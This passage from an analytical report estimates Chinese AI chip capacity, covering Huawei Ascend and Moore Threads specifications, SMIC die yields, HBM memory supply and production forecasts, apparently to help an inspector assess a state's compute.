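The earlier date for the 960DT may not bring large clusters forward by as much. 董 reports that the air-cooled version of the SuperPoD built on the 960 will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027, and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth. Until then, buyers of the first 960DTs would have to connect them in smaller servers or build their own network. A state in a hurry might do so and accept somewhat lower utilisation.

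The new system is also smaller than Huawei first planned. In 2025, Xu announced a 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E that Huawei presented in 2026 has up to 4,096. Its 8 EFLOP/s in FP8 is the same as the full 950 system's. Huawei may still build the larger version, but the change suggests that very large systems are hard to deliver as announced.

In return, Huawei promises better reliability. The Atlas 960E uses 5,500 optical units mounted close to the chips, instead of the 48,000 separate transceivers a conventional design would need. Huawei expects this to save 550 kW, double the time between faults and keep the system available 99.8% of the time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 25 such systems. If their faults were independent, all 25 would be available together about 95% of the time. That would be good for a long training run, but the figures are Huawei's and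 customers have not yet tested them.

The 960DT's memory is less certain. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), citing The Register, lists 288 GB with 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Lockwood could not trace the capacity figure to a source, but it matches Huawei's 2025 promise to double the 950DT's 144 GB.

Huawei has kept to its schedule so far, releasing both 950 chips on time, but the DTs in the products described above are slower than it announced. They reach 919 or 804 TFLOP/s in FP8, compared with the announced 1,000.

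Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that industry experts think Huawei may understate its chips' performance to stay below the thresholds in US export rules. That motive is doubtful, because the 950DT's published TPP is already well above 4,800, where the strictest controls begin. Independent measurements of training speed would show whether Huawei's published figures are accurate.

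### Why Nvidia stays ahead

The dates above suggest a lag of about four years or slightly more, compared with the three to four years that Epoch AI expects until at least 2030. The H100 began shipping in 2022, more than four years before Huawei's first chip of the same FP8 speed is due. The B200 arrived in late 2024, about four years before the 970 is due, and the 970 will still be somewhat slower.

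A steady lag in years can go together with large swings in the ratio between the two companies' best chips, because they release new generations at different times. Epoch AI's projection that the FP4 gap will reach 17.5 times in 2027 compares Rubin with the Ascend 950. It was published before Huawei moved up the 960DT. On the new schedule, the gap peaks when Rubin ships and then falls by half:

| Comparison in FP4 | Gap |
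|---|---|
| B300 and Ascend 950 | 6.75× |
| Rubin and Ascend 950 | 17.5× |
| Rubin and Ascend 960 (from early 2027) | 8.75× |

The gap could widen again in 2028. Nvidia plans an improved Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to be one to two times as fast as Rubin, and then a new generation called Feynman.

Nvidia's first advantage is transistor density. TSMC's process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on a chip. SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns with repeated exposures on older machines, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead in density until 2030.

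Huawei must therefore get most of its planned gains from using more silicon. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, so doubling the 950's speed would take about 1,600 mm² of compute dies instead of 800, unless Huawei also improves the design of the cores. The 970 will probably move to a process only about 20% denser, so it would need about 2,700 mm² to quadruple the 950's speed. A single die can't be much larger than 850 mm², so the 970 would need at least four compute dies in one package.

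This makes packaging the second difficulty. A larger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory. Nvidia faces the same problem, but its supplier, TSMC, has more experience and plans packages that hold 9.5 times the area of a full-size die in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

Third, Nvidia reportedly plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another in Feynman, which is due in 2028. Two layers made on TSMC's process for that generation would give over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of package area, nearly four times as many as the Ascend 970's single layer.

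### LogicFolding

Huawei is working on stacked logic too, called LogicFolding. It splits a block of circuits between two dies and bonds them face to face, directly joining tiny copper pads on each. The stack fits more transistors in the same area, and some signals take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die. A chip's slowest signal path limits its clock speed, so shortening that path can allow a higher clock speed.

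Huawei also hopes to stack memory on top of the compute die. At present, data enters and leaves the die through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge length for connections, so larger dies are harder to keep supplied with data. Memory placed above the die could connect across its whole surface.

The first product is a phone processor, the 2026 Kirin. Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the power saving and the higher clock speed come at different settings, so a user can't have both at once.

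A large accelerator is much harder to stack than a phone chip. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, so about half of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies and about 1% of their stacks would work. For dies the size of the Ascend 950's, the same calculation gives 35% and 12%. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies and bonding only good ones, and export controls do not cover the machines for that step. It would still have to remove hundreds of watts of heat from the stack, whereas a phone processor produces about 10 watts.

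Huawei plans to refine the method on phone chips for several years before first using it in an Ascend chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Until then, its accelerators can become faster only through larger packages and modest improvements in SMIC's process. By 2031 Huawei aims to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, several generations beyond anything SMIC can print in a single layer.

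## Cambricon, Moore Threads and other Chinese accelerators

Huawei is China's largest AI chipmaker, but other Chinese companies together sell about as much. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese chips had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that Huawei accounted for about half of those sales. His figures come from the market research firm IDC. The other makers include Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, Biren, and the chip units of the internet companies Baidu (Kunlun) and Alibaba (T-Head). An inspector who counted only Huawei's Ascend chips would miss part of a state's stock.

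Few of these companies publish how efficiently their chips train models. Moore Threads is one of the exceptions, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, having released results for a 10,000-chip cluster in December 2025. Its flagship chip, the MTT S5000, is therefore a useful test of what a non-Huawei Chinese accelerator can do, although nearly all the figures come from the company itself.

### The MTT S5000

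Moore Threads' *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report for 2025, lists the S5000's peak speed as up to 1,000 TFLOP/s without sparsity, but does not specify the number format. That would match the H100 if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but would be half the H100's speed if it is for FP8.

Moore Threads' later *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026), a white paper on using the chip for inference, estimates that a server with eight S5000s could earn 646,000 yuan a month, or 161,500 yuan per PFLOP/s of computing power. These figures imply 4 PFLOP/s per server, or 500 TFLOP/s per chip. The simplest explanation is that the S5000 reaches 500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,000 in FP8, and the calculations below assume this.

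The table compares it with two Huawei chips and the H100. The 950PR figures come from a Huawei white paper, as listed by Lockwood in *Ascend 910*.

| | MTT S5000 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | about 500 (inferred) | 486 | 780 | 989.5 |
| Peak in FP8 (TFLOP/s) | 1,000 | 919 | no FP8 | 1,979 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB |
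| Memory speed | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H100e, by TPP | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1 |

On paper the S5000 is close to a 950PR with less memory, which matters for very large models. Training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs 26 TB of memory, which would take at least 320 S5000s in 40 servers. Moore Threads gives the speed between chips as about 800 GB/s, but its reference network for inference connects servers at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. Much of the traffic for such a model would have to cross these slower links between servers, unlike in a CloudMatrix 384. Moore Threads has announced plans for a larger system, the MTT C256.

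### FP8 outside Huawei

Moore Threads' S5000 supports FP8, according to company documents, although Huawei's Ascend 950PR is sometimes described as the only Chinese chip that does. Chen and Li (2025), two brokerage analysts, wrote in July 2025 that Moore Threads had added FP8 in its 2024 chip generation, which includes the S5000. The 950PR did not go on sale until March 2026. Moore Threads calls the S5000 one of the first Chinese chips of its kind to support FP8, which suggests that there are others.

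The mistake may come from a similar claim about FP4. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* described the card built on the 950PR as the first Chinese accelerator optimised for FP4, and TrendForce also covered the launch in terms of FP4 speed. The S5000 does not support FP4, but Moore Threads' next design, Huagang, will.

Moore Threads' product page for the MTT S5000 claims that FP8 improves training performance by over 30%. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that training in FP8 is up to 22% faster than in BF16. Both gains are far below the doubling in the specifications, partly because the chips also spend time on work other than arithmetic.

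If FP8 speeds up an H100 by 22% to 30%, a 910C at the same utilisation is 61% to 65% as fast as the H100, compared with 39% if the H100 gets the full doubling. The newer 950DT would need a 43% gain from FP8 to match the 910C. Larger models may gain more from FP8 because the big matrix multiplications it accelerates take up more of their running time.

### Training on 10,000 chips

Moore Threads reports that its 10,000-chip cluster reaches 60% utilisation on dense models and 40% on mixture-of-experts models. According to the product page, the dense result is for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and the mixture-of-experts result is for a DeepSeek design with 236 billion parameters.

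A utilisation of 60% is high, above both Huawei's 52% for Pangu Ultra and the usual range for large runs, but it is consistent with another of the company's claims. Moore Threads says the S5000 achieves over 74% of the training performance of leading foreign chips, and one of the chips it uses for comparison has the H100's specifications. At 60% of 500 TFLOP/s, an S5000 does 300 TFLOP/s of useful work. If that is 74% of the H100's performance, the H100 was doing about 405 TFLOP/s, or 41% of its 16-bit peak, which is normal. If Moore Threads had measured utilisation against 1,000 TFLOP/s instead, the same calculation would put the H100 at an implausible 82%. Both claims come from the same company, so their agreement is better evidence of which peak it used than of whether the results are true.

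At 40% utilisation on mixture-of-experts models, Moore Threads' S5000 delivers about 200 TFLOP/s per chip. The Shenzhen team that trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro got about 267 TFLOP/s from each 910C at a lower utilisation of 34%. V4-Pro is nearly seven times as large as the model Moore Threads used and harder to spread over many chips, so the S5000's utilisation would probably be below 40% on it. Even at 40%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 579 days on 10,000 S5000s, compared with 434 days on the same number of 910Cs.

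Those times leave out interruptions. Moore Threads says its cluster spent more than 90% of its time on productive training, a figure most developers don't provide. That would lengthen the 579 days to at most 643. Tech Buzz China assumed only 40% to 75% for the 50,000-chip cluster that trained Meituan's LongCat-2.0, so Moore Threads' claim is optimistic, though its cluster is much smaller.

To check that its chips train a model correctly, the company also compared the 236-billion-parameter run with one on foreign chips, and found that the model's error differed by only 0.6% over the first 30,000 training steps. This is good evidence against a serious arithmetic fault, but it doesn't show that the cluster can run for months, because those steps may not have taken long. DeepSeek's own model of that size, V2, uses 21 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 38 million tokens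 per step for most of its run. With the same settings, 30,000 steps would take roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 S5000s could do in less than a day at 40% utilisation.

### How many chips the other makers ship

Cambricon is a larger supplier than Moore Threads. Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report, puts 2025 revenue at 6.5 billion yuan. That is more than five times its 2024 revenue and over four times Moore Threads' 1.5 billion. According to Chan, Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, most of them made in China. He cites a Bloomberg report whose headline calls this a tripling of output.

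If 500,000 is three times the 2025 figure, Cambricon made about 170,000 chips that year and earned an average of about 39,000 yuan ($5,800) on each. That is less than a third of the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT. Many of the chips may therefore be small ones for inference, and an analyst should not treat all 500,000 as training chips.

Moore Threads does not appear to publish how many S5000s it sells, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. TrendForce reports that in March 2026 the company won a 660 million yuan order for a computing cluster, described as a 10,000-chip system. If the order covers all 10,000 chips, each chip and its share of the servers and network cost 66,000 yuan. Moore Threads' revenue grew 147.42% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). If sales grow at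 that rate for the whole year, revenue will reach 3.7 billion yuan, equal to about 56,000 chips at that price. The true number could be lower, because Moore Threads also sells graphics cards and the order may cover fewer than 10,000 chips.

Moore Threads designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. Chinese accelerator makers, including Huawei, need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba to compete with Huawei for the Chinese supply.

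### Why a mixed stock does not add up

A state might own 100,000 Ascends and 100,000 chips from other makers but be unable to use all 200,000 in one training run, because the chips would have to work on the same model and combine their results at every step.

The first obstacle is software. Huawei's chips run on CANN and Moore Threads' on MUSA, and code tuned for one does not run well on the other. Moore Threads offers a tool that converts programs written for Nvidia's CUDA, and claims it cuts weeks of work to hours. But converted programs still need tuning. A developer using two makers' chips would have to do the kind of tuning the Shenzhen team did on the 910C for each maker's chips, and then make the two versions work together.

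The chips also have to exchange data, and each maker's fast links connect only its own chips, so traffic between the two groups must use an ordinary network. It works best to give each group complete copies of the model, so that only the corrections cross between them. For a model with 135 billion parameters, the corrections total about 270 GB per step at two bytes each. If 64 chips hold each copy, every chip has to send about 4 GB, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 50 GB/s. That amount of data is manageable, but the makers' communication libraries still have to work together.

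Chips can also use different number formats. Moore Threads proposes pairing the S5000 with another company's GPU for inference, with the S5000 processing the prompt and the other GPU generating the answer. Unless both chips use the same version of FP8, scale factors and memory layout, software has to convert the data passed between them. The white paper's performance tests used S5000s for both jobs, so they did not measure how well the mixed setup works. Training on mixed chips would be harder because data has to flow in both directions at every step.

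Finally, the chips run at different speeds. If a developer with 10,000 910Cs doing 267 TFLOP/s each adds S5000s doing 200 and gives every chip the same amount of work, the 910Cs must wait for the S5000s.

| S5000s added | Speed with equal work per chip | Speed with work matched to each chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.75 |

(Speeds are relative to the 910Cs alone and ignore losses in the network between the two groups.)

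If every chip gets the same amount of work, adding up to 3,350 S5000s does not speed up the run, and adding only a few slows it down. A developer can avoid this by giving the slower chips less text to process, but must then adjust the split whenever chips fail. Faults would also be harder to find, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and engineers would have more trouble telling an error from normal variation.

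A state could still benefit from owning several makers' chips without combining them in one training run. It could move its everyday inference to other makers' chips to free its Ascends for training. It could also use those other chips for the parts of post-training that resemble inference. An inspector should therefore also count chips that are poor at training, because each one may free a better chip for that work.

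### How much they add to Huawei's total

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. The table gives three estimates of what the other makers could add. All three assume that their average chip matches an S5000 (0.51 H100e), which is probably generous given Cambricon's low revenue per chip.

| Basis | Chips | H100e | Addition to Huawei's output |
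|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made HBM left over by Huawei | 85,000 | 43,000 | 5% |
| Cambricon's plan plus the Moore Threads estimate | 556,000 | 280,000 | 32% |
| The other makers' 2025 sales, repeated in 2026 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 46% |

The lowest estimate uses Epoch AI's assumptions that Huawei takes 75% of the HBM from CXMT, China's main producer, and all the output of a smaller producer. It also assumes 80 GB per chip and excludes foreign memory, which some makers may have stockpiled. The middle estimate leaves out Hygon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, but relies on Cambricon meeting an ambitious target. The highest estimate assumes that IDC's market shares are based on the number of chips, not their value, and applies them to Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025.

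As a working estimate, the other makers add about a third to Huawei's nominal output. They add much less to the largest single training run a state could carry out, because the developer would probably use chips from one maker, which on these numbers would almost certainly be Huawei.

Smaller makers still matter if an agreement sets a fixed threshold for training compute. At 200 TFLOP/s each, the 56,000 chips that Moore Threads might sell in 2026 could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 103 days if they ran without interruption. The state would first have to gather the chips, and Global Times reports that customers have installed Moore Threads' S5000s in Beijing, Wuxi, Hangzhou and other cities. The state would also have to run them in a cluster more than five times as large as the one for which Moore Threads has published results.

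## Yield, memory and how many chips China can make

To make an accelerator, Huawei needs working compute dies, memory, and a packaging line that can join the two without damaging either. Whichever of these is scarcest limits its output. In 2024 and 2025 Huawei relied heavily on foreign dies and memory, so its output in those years is a poor guide to how many chips China can make by itself.

### Reported yields at SMIC

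Public figures for SMIC's yield on Ascend dies come from unnamed sources or analysts' estimates, and they disagree. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier, and that the production line had become profitable for the first time. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025) relayed the report. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, added that Huawei was aiming for 60%.

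*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published soon afterwards by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry sources who said that the newspaper was wrong and that the yield was still about 20%. At that yield, about 16 of the roughly 80 Ascend dies on a wafer worked fully. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may also have counted dies that work at reduced performance. Some of those dies are still useful because Huawei sells 910Bs with different numbers of active cores, though CSIS reports little demand for the weaker ones. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30%, according to the technology site Wccftech.

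No reliable figure seems to have appeared since. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported in May that SMIC still got substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC, but gave no percentage. Wccftech relayed one leaker's claim of 60–70% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which another leaker said was made up. The best available range is therefore 20–40%, from early 2025. Yields have probably risen since then. CSIS expected them to, because SMIC was short of inspection equipment and about to receive more.

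### The yield formula

The standard formula shows how yield depends on the size of the die:

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

The formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. A die then has area × defect density defects on average, and the formula gives the probability that it has none.

Each compute die in a 910C measures about 665 mm², or 6.65 cm². If 40% of them work, the defect density is −ln(0.4) ÷ 6.65, or about 0.138 defects per cm². The Ascend 950's dies measure about 400 mm², so at the same density their yield would be exp(−4 × 0.138), or about 58%.

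A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, about 143 compared with 80 of the larger ones. One wafer therefore gives either 32 good larger dies, enough for 16 two-die 910Cs, or 82 good smaller dies, enough for 41 two-die 950s. The table shows the same calculation for the other reported yields.

| Yield of a 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die | 910Cs per wafer | 950s per wafer |
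|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (CSIS's sources) | 0.24 | 38% | 8 | 27 |
| 30% (Mizuho) | 0.18 | 48% | 12 | 35 |
| 40% (Financial Times) | 0.14 | 58% | 16 | 41 |
| 60% (Huawei's target) | 0.08 | 74% | 24 | 53 |

Smaller dies help most when yields are poor. At the top of the table, where yields are lowest, Huawei gets more than three times as many 950s as 910Cs from a wafer. At the bottom, it gets only about twice as many. Each 950DT is slower than a 910C at 16 bits, but at a defect density of 0.14, a wafer of 950DTs provides 1.8 times as much 16-bit computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. If the 950DTs train in FP8, their wafer provides 3.4 times as much computing power as the 910Cs do at 16 bits.

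These figures show only the effect of die size. SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, and new processes usually start with more defects. If SMIC had 0.14 defects per cm² on the old process and 0.24 on the new one, the yield would be 38% for the 950's smaller dies and 40% for the 910C's. Huawei would still get 27 chips per wafer with the 950, compared with 16 for the 910C. The calculation also leaves out the 950's two input/output dies.

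Packaging causes further losses. CSIS's sources said about 75% of 910Cs survive it, which would leave 12 of the 16 chips. If the same share of 950s survive, 31 of the 41 would remain.

The formula can also help judge between the competing yield figures. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50–70%, and Epoch AI puts the size of one such processor at 137 mm². A 70% yield at that size means 0.26 defects per cm², which would give an 18% yield on a 910C die. A 40% yield on the 910C die would imply 83% on the phone chip, well above CSIS's range. The phone figures support the lower estimate for early 2025. This is only a rough check, because both of CSIS's figures come from the same kind of anonymous source, and the formula underestimates the yield of a die on which Huawei can switch off faulty cores.

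### SMIC has enough wafers

Even at these yields, Ascends need only a small share of SMIC's advanced production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 31 finished chips per wafer, their compute dies would take about 2,900 wafers a month, or 5% of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity. At the defect density implied by a 20% yield on 910C dies, they would take about 7% of that capacity.

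CSIS made a similar calculation for the 910C. SMIC hoped to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025. If it had used them all for Ascends, a 20% yield would have given Huawei enough dies for 400,000 910Cs a month. SMIC will not do that, because Huawei also needs wafers for phones, laptops and network equipment, and SMIC has other customers. Tom's Hardware notes, for example, that Cambricon's plan to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026 depends partly on the same production lines.

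SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of wafer processing to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If SMIC started more wafers for Huawei in January, the extra chips would not be ready until about September.

### Foreign dies

Huawei used shell companies to order Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei received more than 2 million dies. Patel and colleagues estimated the number at more than 2.9 million and expected Huawei to use up the stock by about mid-2026. The orders ended after TSMC's role became public, and in January 2025 a US rule tightened the checks on such customers.

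These dies may account for most of Huawei's output in those two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. These chips contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei needed about 2.6 million, fewer than it reportedly got from TSMC. SMIC also made Ascend dies, so Huawei probably entered 2026 with unused dies in stock. Its shipments through 2025 therefore don't show that SMIC can supply Ascend dies in volume. The 950 will be the first real test of that, because Huawei depends much more on SMIC for it.

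### Foreign memory

Huawei also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month. China's total reached 13 million, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung.

Epoch AI used this total to estimate how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026.

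| | HBM stacks (16 GB each) |
|---|---|
| Bought by Chinese firms before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for chips made in late 2024 and 2025 | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

A 910C uses eight stacks of memory, and Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails, so the remaining memory is enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. The total is 430,000 910Cs for 2026, which would use up the stockpile.

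The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. Epoch AI based it on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls it highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who had earlier reported on the two distributors, believed that this trade had stopped by September 2025 but that some other smuggling continued. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were still looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

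### Estimates for 2025

Estimates of how many Ascends Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of five.

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer |
| Financial Times | 400,000 (planned) |
| Mizuho | Over 700,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |
| Nvidia | 1 million |

The lowest figure, 200,000 chips a year, comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he gave it to Congress in June 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him using the words "production capacity", so he may have meant only chips with dies from SMIC, leaving out the TSMC stock. At a 20% die yield and 75% packaging yield, SMIC could have made the dies for 200,000 910Cs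 with about 2,800 wafers a month, a seventh of the 20,000 it was then processing at 7 nanometres. The figure is therefore plausible for domestic production, but probably far too low for all the Ascends Huawei could ship.

Nvidia gave the US government its figure of 1 million while seeking permission to sell more chips to China, according to The Wire China, which saw the document (*Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case*, 2026). Nvidia had a reason to make Huawei look strong, while Kessler's department had a reason to show that its controls were working. The two estimates in the middle are more detailed, but Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so their close agreement should not add much confidence.

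The totals also combine chips with different computing power. A 910B counts as about 0.4 H100-equivalents (H100e) and a 910C as 0.79. With Patel and colleagues' mix, the 2025 output comes to about 580,000 H100e. Some forecasts count dies instead of chips. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* repeats a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, which is enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips.

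### The 1.5 million chips of 2026

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which is also how many Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The table divides these chips by memory source. The H100e column uses Epoch AI's method, which counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100.

| Chip and memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR, memory probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
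| 910C, stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will ship an estimated 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, it is no more than 6%.

Only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from chips with Chinese HBM. More than two-fifths comes from chips with foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once. The rest comes from the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM.

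In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast far fewer Ascends for 2026, about 300,000. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is similar, at 240,000. The totals differ mainly because Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and did not expect Huawei to mass-produce an Ascend without HBM. They also calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies it could get, so by their figures the memory shortage cuts potential output by more than 90%.

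The 2026 estimate therefore depends most on its assumption about the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks the chip's memory is not HBM, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* calls it HBM. If Tom's Hardware is right, Huawei would struggle to make 750,000 units, because the 950PR would face the same HBM shortage as the other chips.

### Can China make HBM?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that China's HBM production started later than forecasters assumed. In April, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT had missed its target of mass-producing HBM3, an older generation, in the first half of the year. CXMT was still ordering only enough materials for samples, and an industry source thought mass production was unlikely before 2027. In September, Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reported that the company had started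 trial production of the next generation, HBM3E. By November, according to Tom's Hardware's overview of the industry, no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

Huawei is still selling the 950DT with HBM of its own design, and does not disclose who makes the memory. Either a Chinese supplier produces more than is publicly known, or Huawei is using foreign memory. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 looks optimistic either way. If the true number were zero, Huawei's output for the year would fall by only about 14%, to 760,000 H100 equivalents, but the forecasts for later years depend much more on CXMT.

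CXMT's main difficulty is yield. Reuters' sources said only 20–30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. High yields are hard to achieve because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack works with probability p, the yield is p⁸, so a 25% yield means 84% of layers work and a 70% yield means 96% do. A modest improvement per layer, from 84% to 90%, would raise CXMT's yield from 25% to 43% and give it 1.7 times as much HBM from the same wafers.

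Huawei also has to share this memory. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027. Shortages have also pushed up prices. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller makers raised theirs by 20–50% in 2026, according to Reuters.

### 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI's projections use SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT will devote to HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished Ascend. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028. It also assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, though Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that XMC's HBM line has started production.

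With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Interpolating between Epoch AI's assumptions gives roughly 450,000 H100e for 2027, if yields don't improve. That is slightly less than the 500,000 H100e from all Huawei's HBM-based chips in 2026, because the foreign stockpile will be gone and CXMT's growth would not quite replace it, even on the assumed schedule. If CXMT falls six months behind, Huawei's HBM-based output would drop by about 40% from 2026.

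More smuggling would raise these figures. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100e. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Huawei could also make more chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory. Epoch AI's projection of just under 1 million H100e leaves these out, so China's total output could be higher. Patel and colleagues think slower memory is unsuitable for reinforcement learning (a stage of post-training) on the leading language models and for serving them to many users. Pre-training depends less on memory speed, and by its specifications the 950PR needs about as many operations per byte as an H100 does in FP8. A state that mainly wanted training capacity could therefore get around much of the HBM shortage,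 though with somewhat lower utilisation. Huawei's published plans to 2029 show no further move away from fast memory, but Epoch AI says a severe shortage could change them.

### 2030

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that Chinese memory makers together will process 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year and devote 30% of them to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

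This is an optimistic scenario. Epoch AI also cites a forecast of 1.4 million memory wafers a month for the end of 2030. If everything else stayed the same, that would give about 8 to 13 million H100e. The result also depends on the specifications of the Ascend 980, which Huawei has not published. Epoch AI assumes the chip will be eight times as fast as the 950 and carry 384 GB of memory.

In that scenario, SMIC's wafers could become scarce again. At the assumed speed, 12 to 18 million H100e is about 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s. Most of Huawei's planned speed increase comes from using more silicon, so a chip eight times as fast as the 950 might need about 5,300 mm² of compute dies on a process 20% denser. At the 58% die yield and 75% packaging yield used above, these chips would take roughly 50,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, compared with fewer than 5,000 for the 950s in 2026. SMIC reportedly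 plans to raise its advanced production to 100,000 wafers a month within about two years and to half a million by 2030. It could easily supply Huawei at half a million wafers a month, but not if production stays near 100,000.

### Which limit binds when

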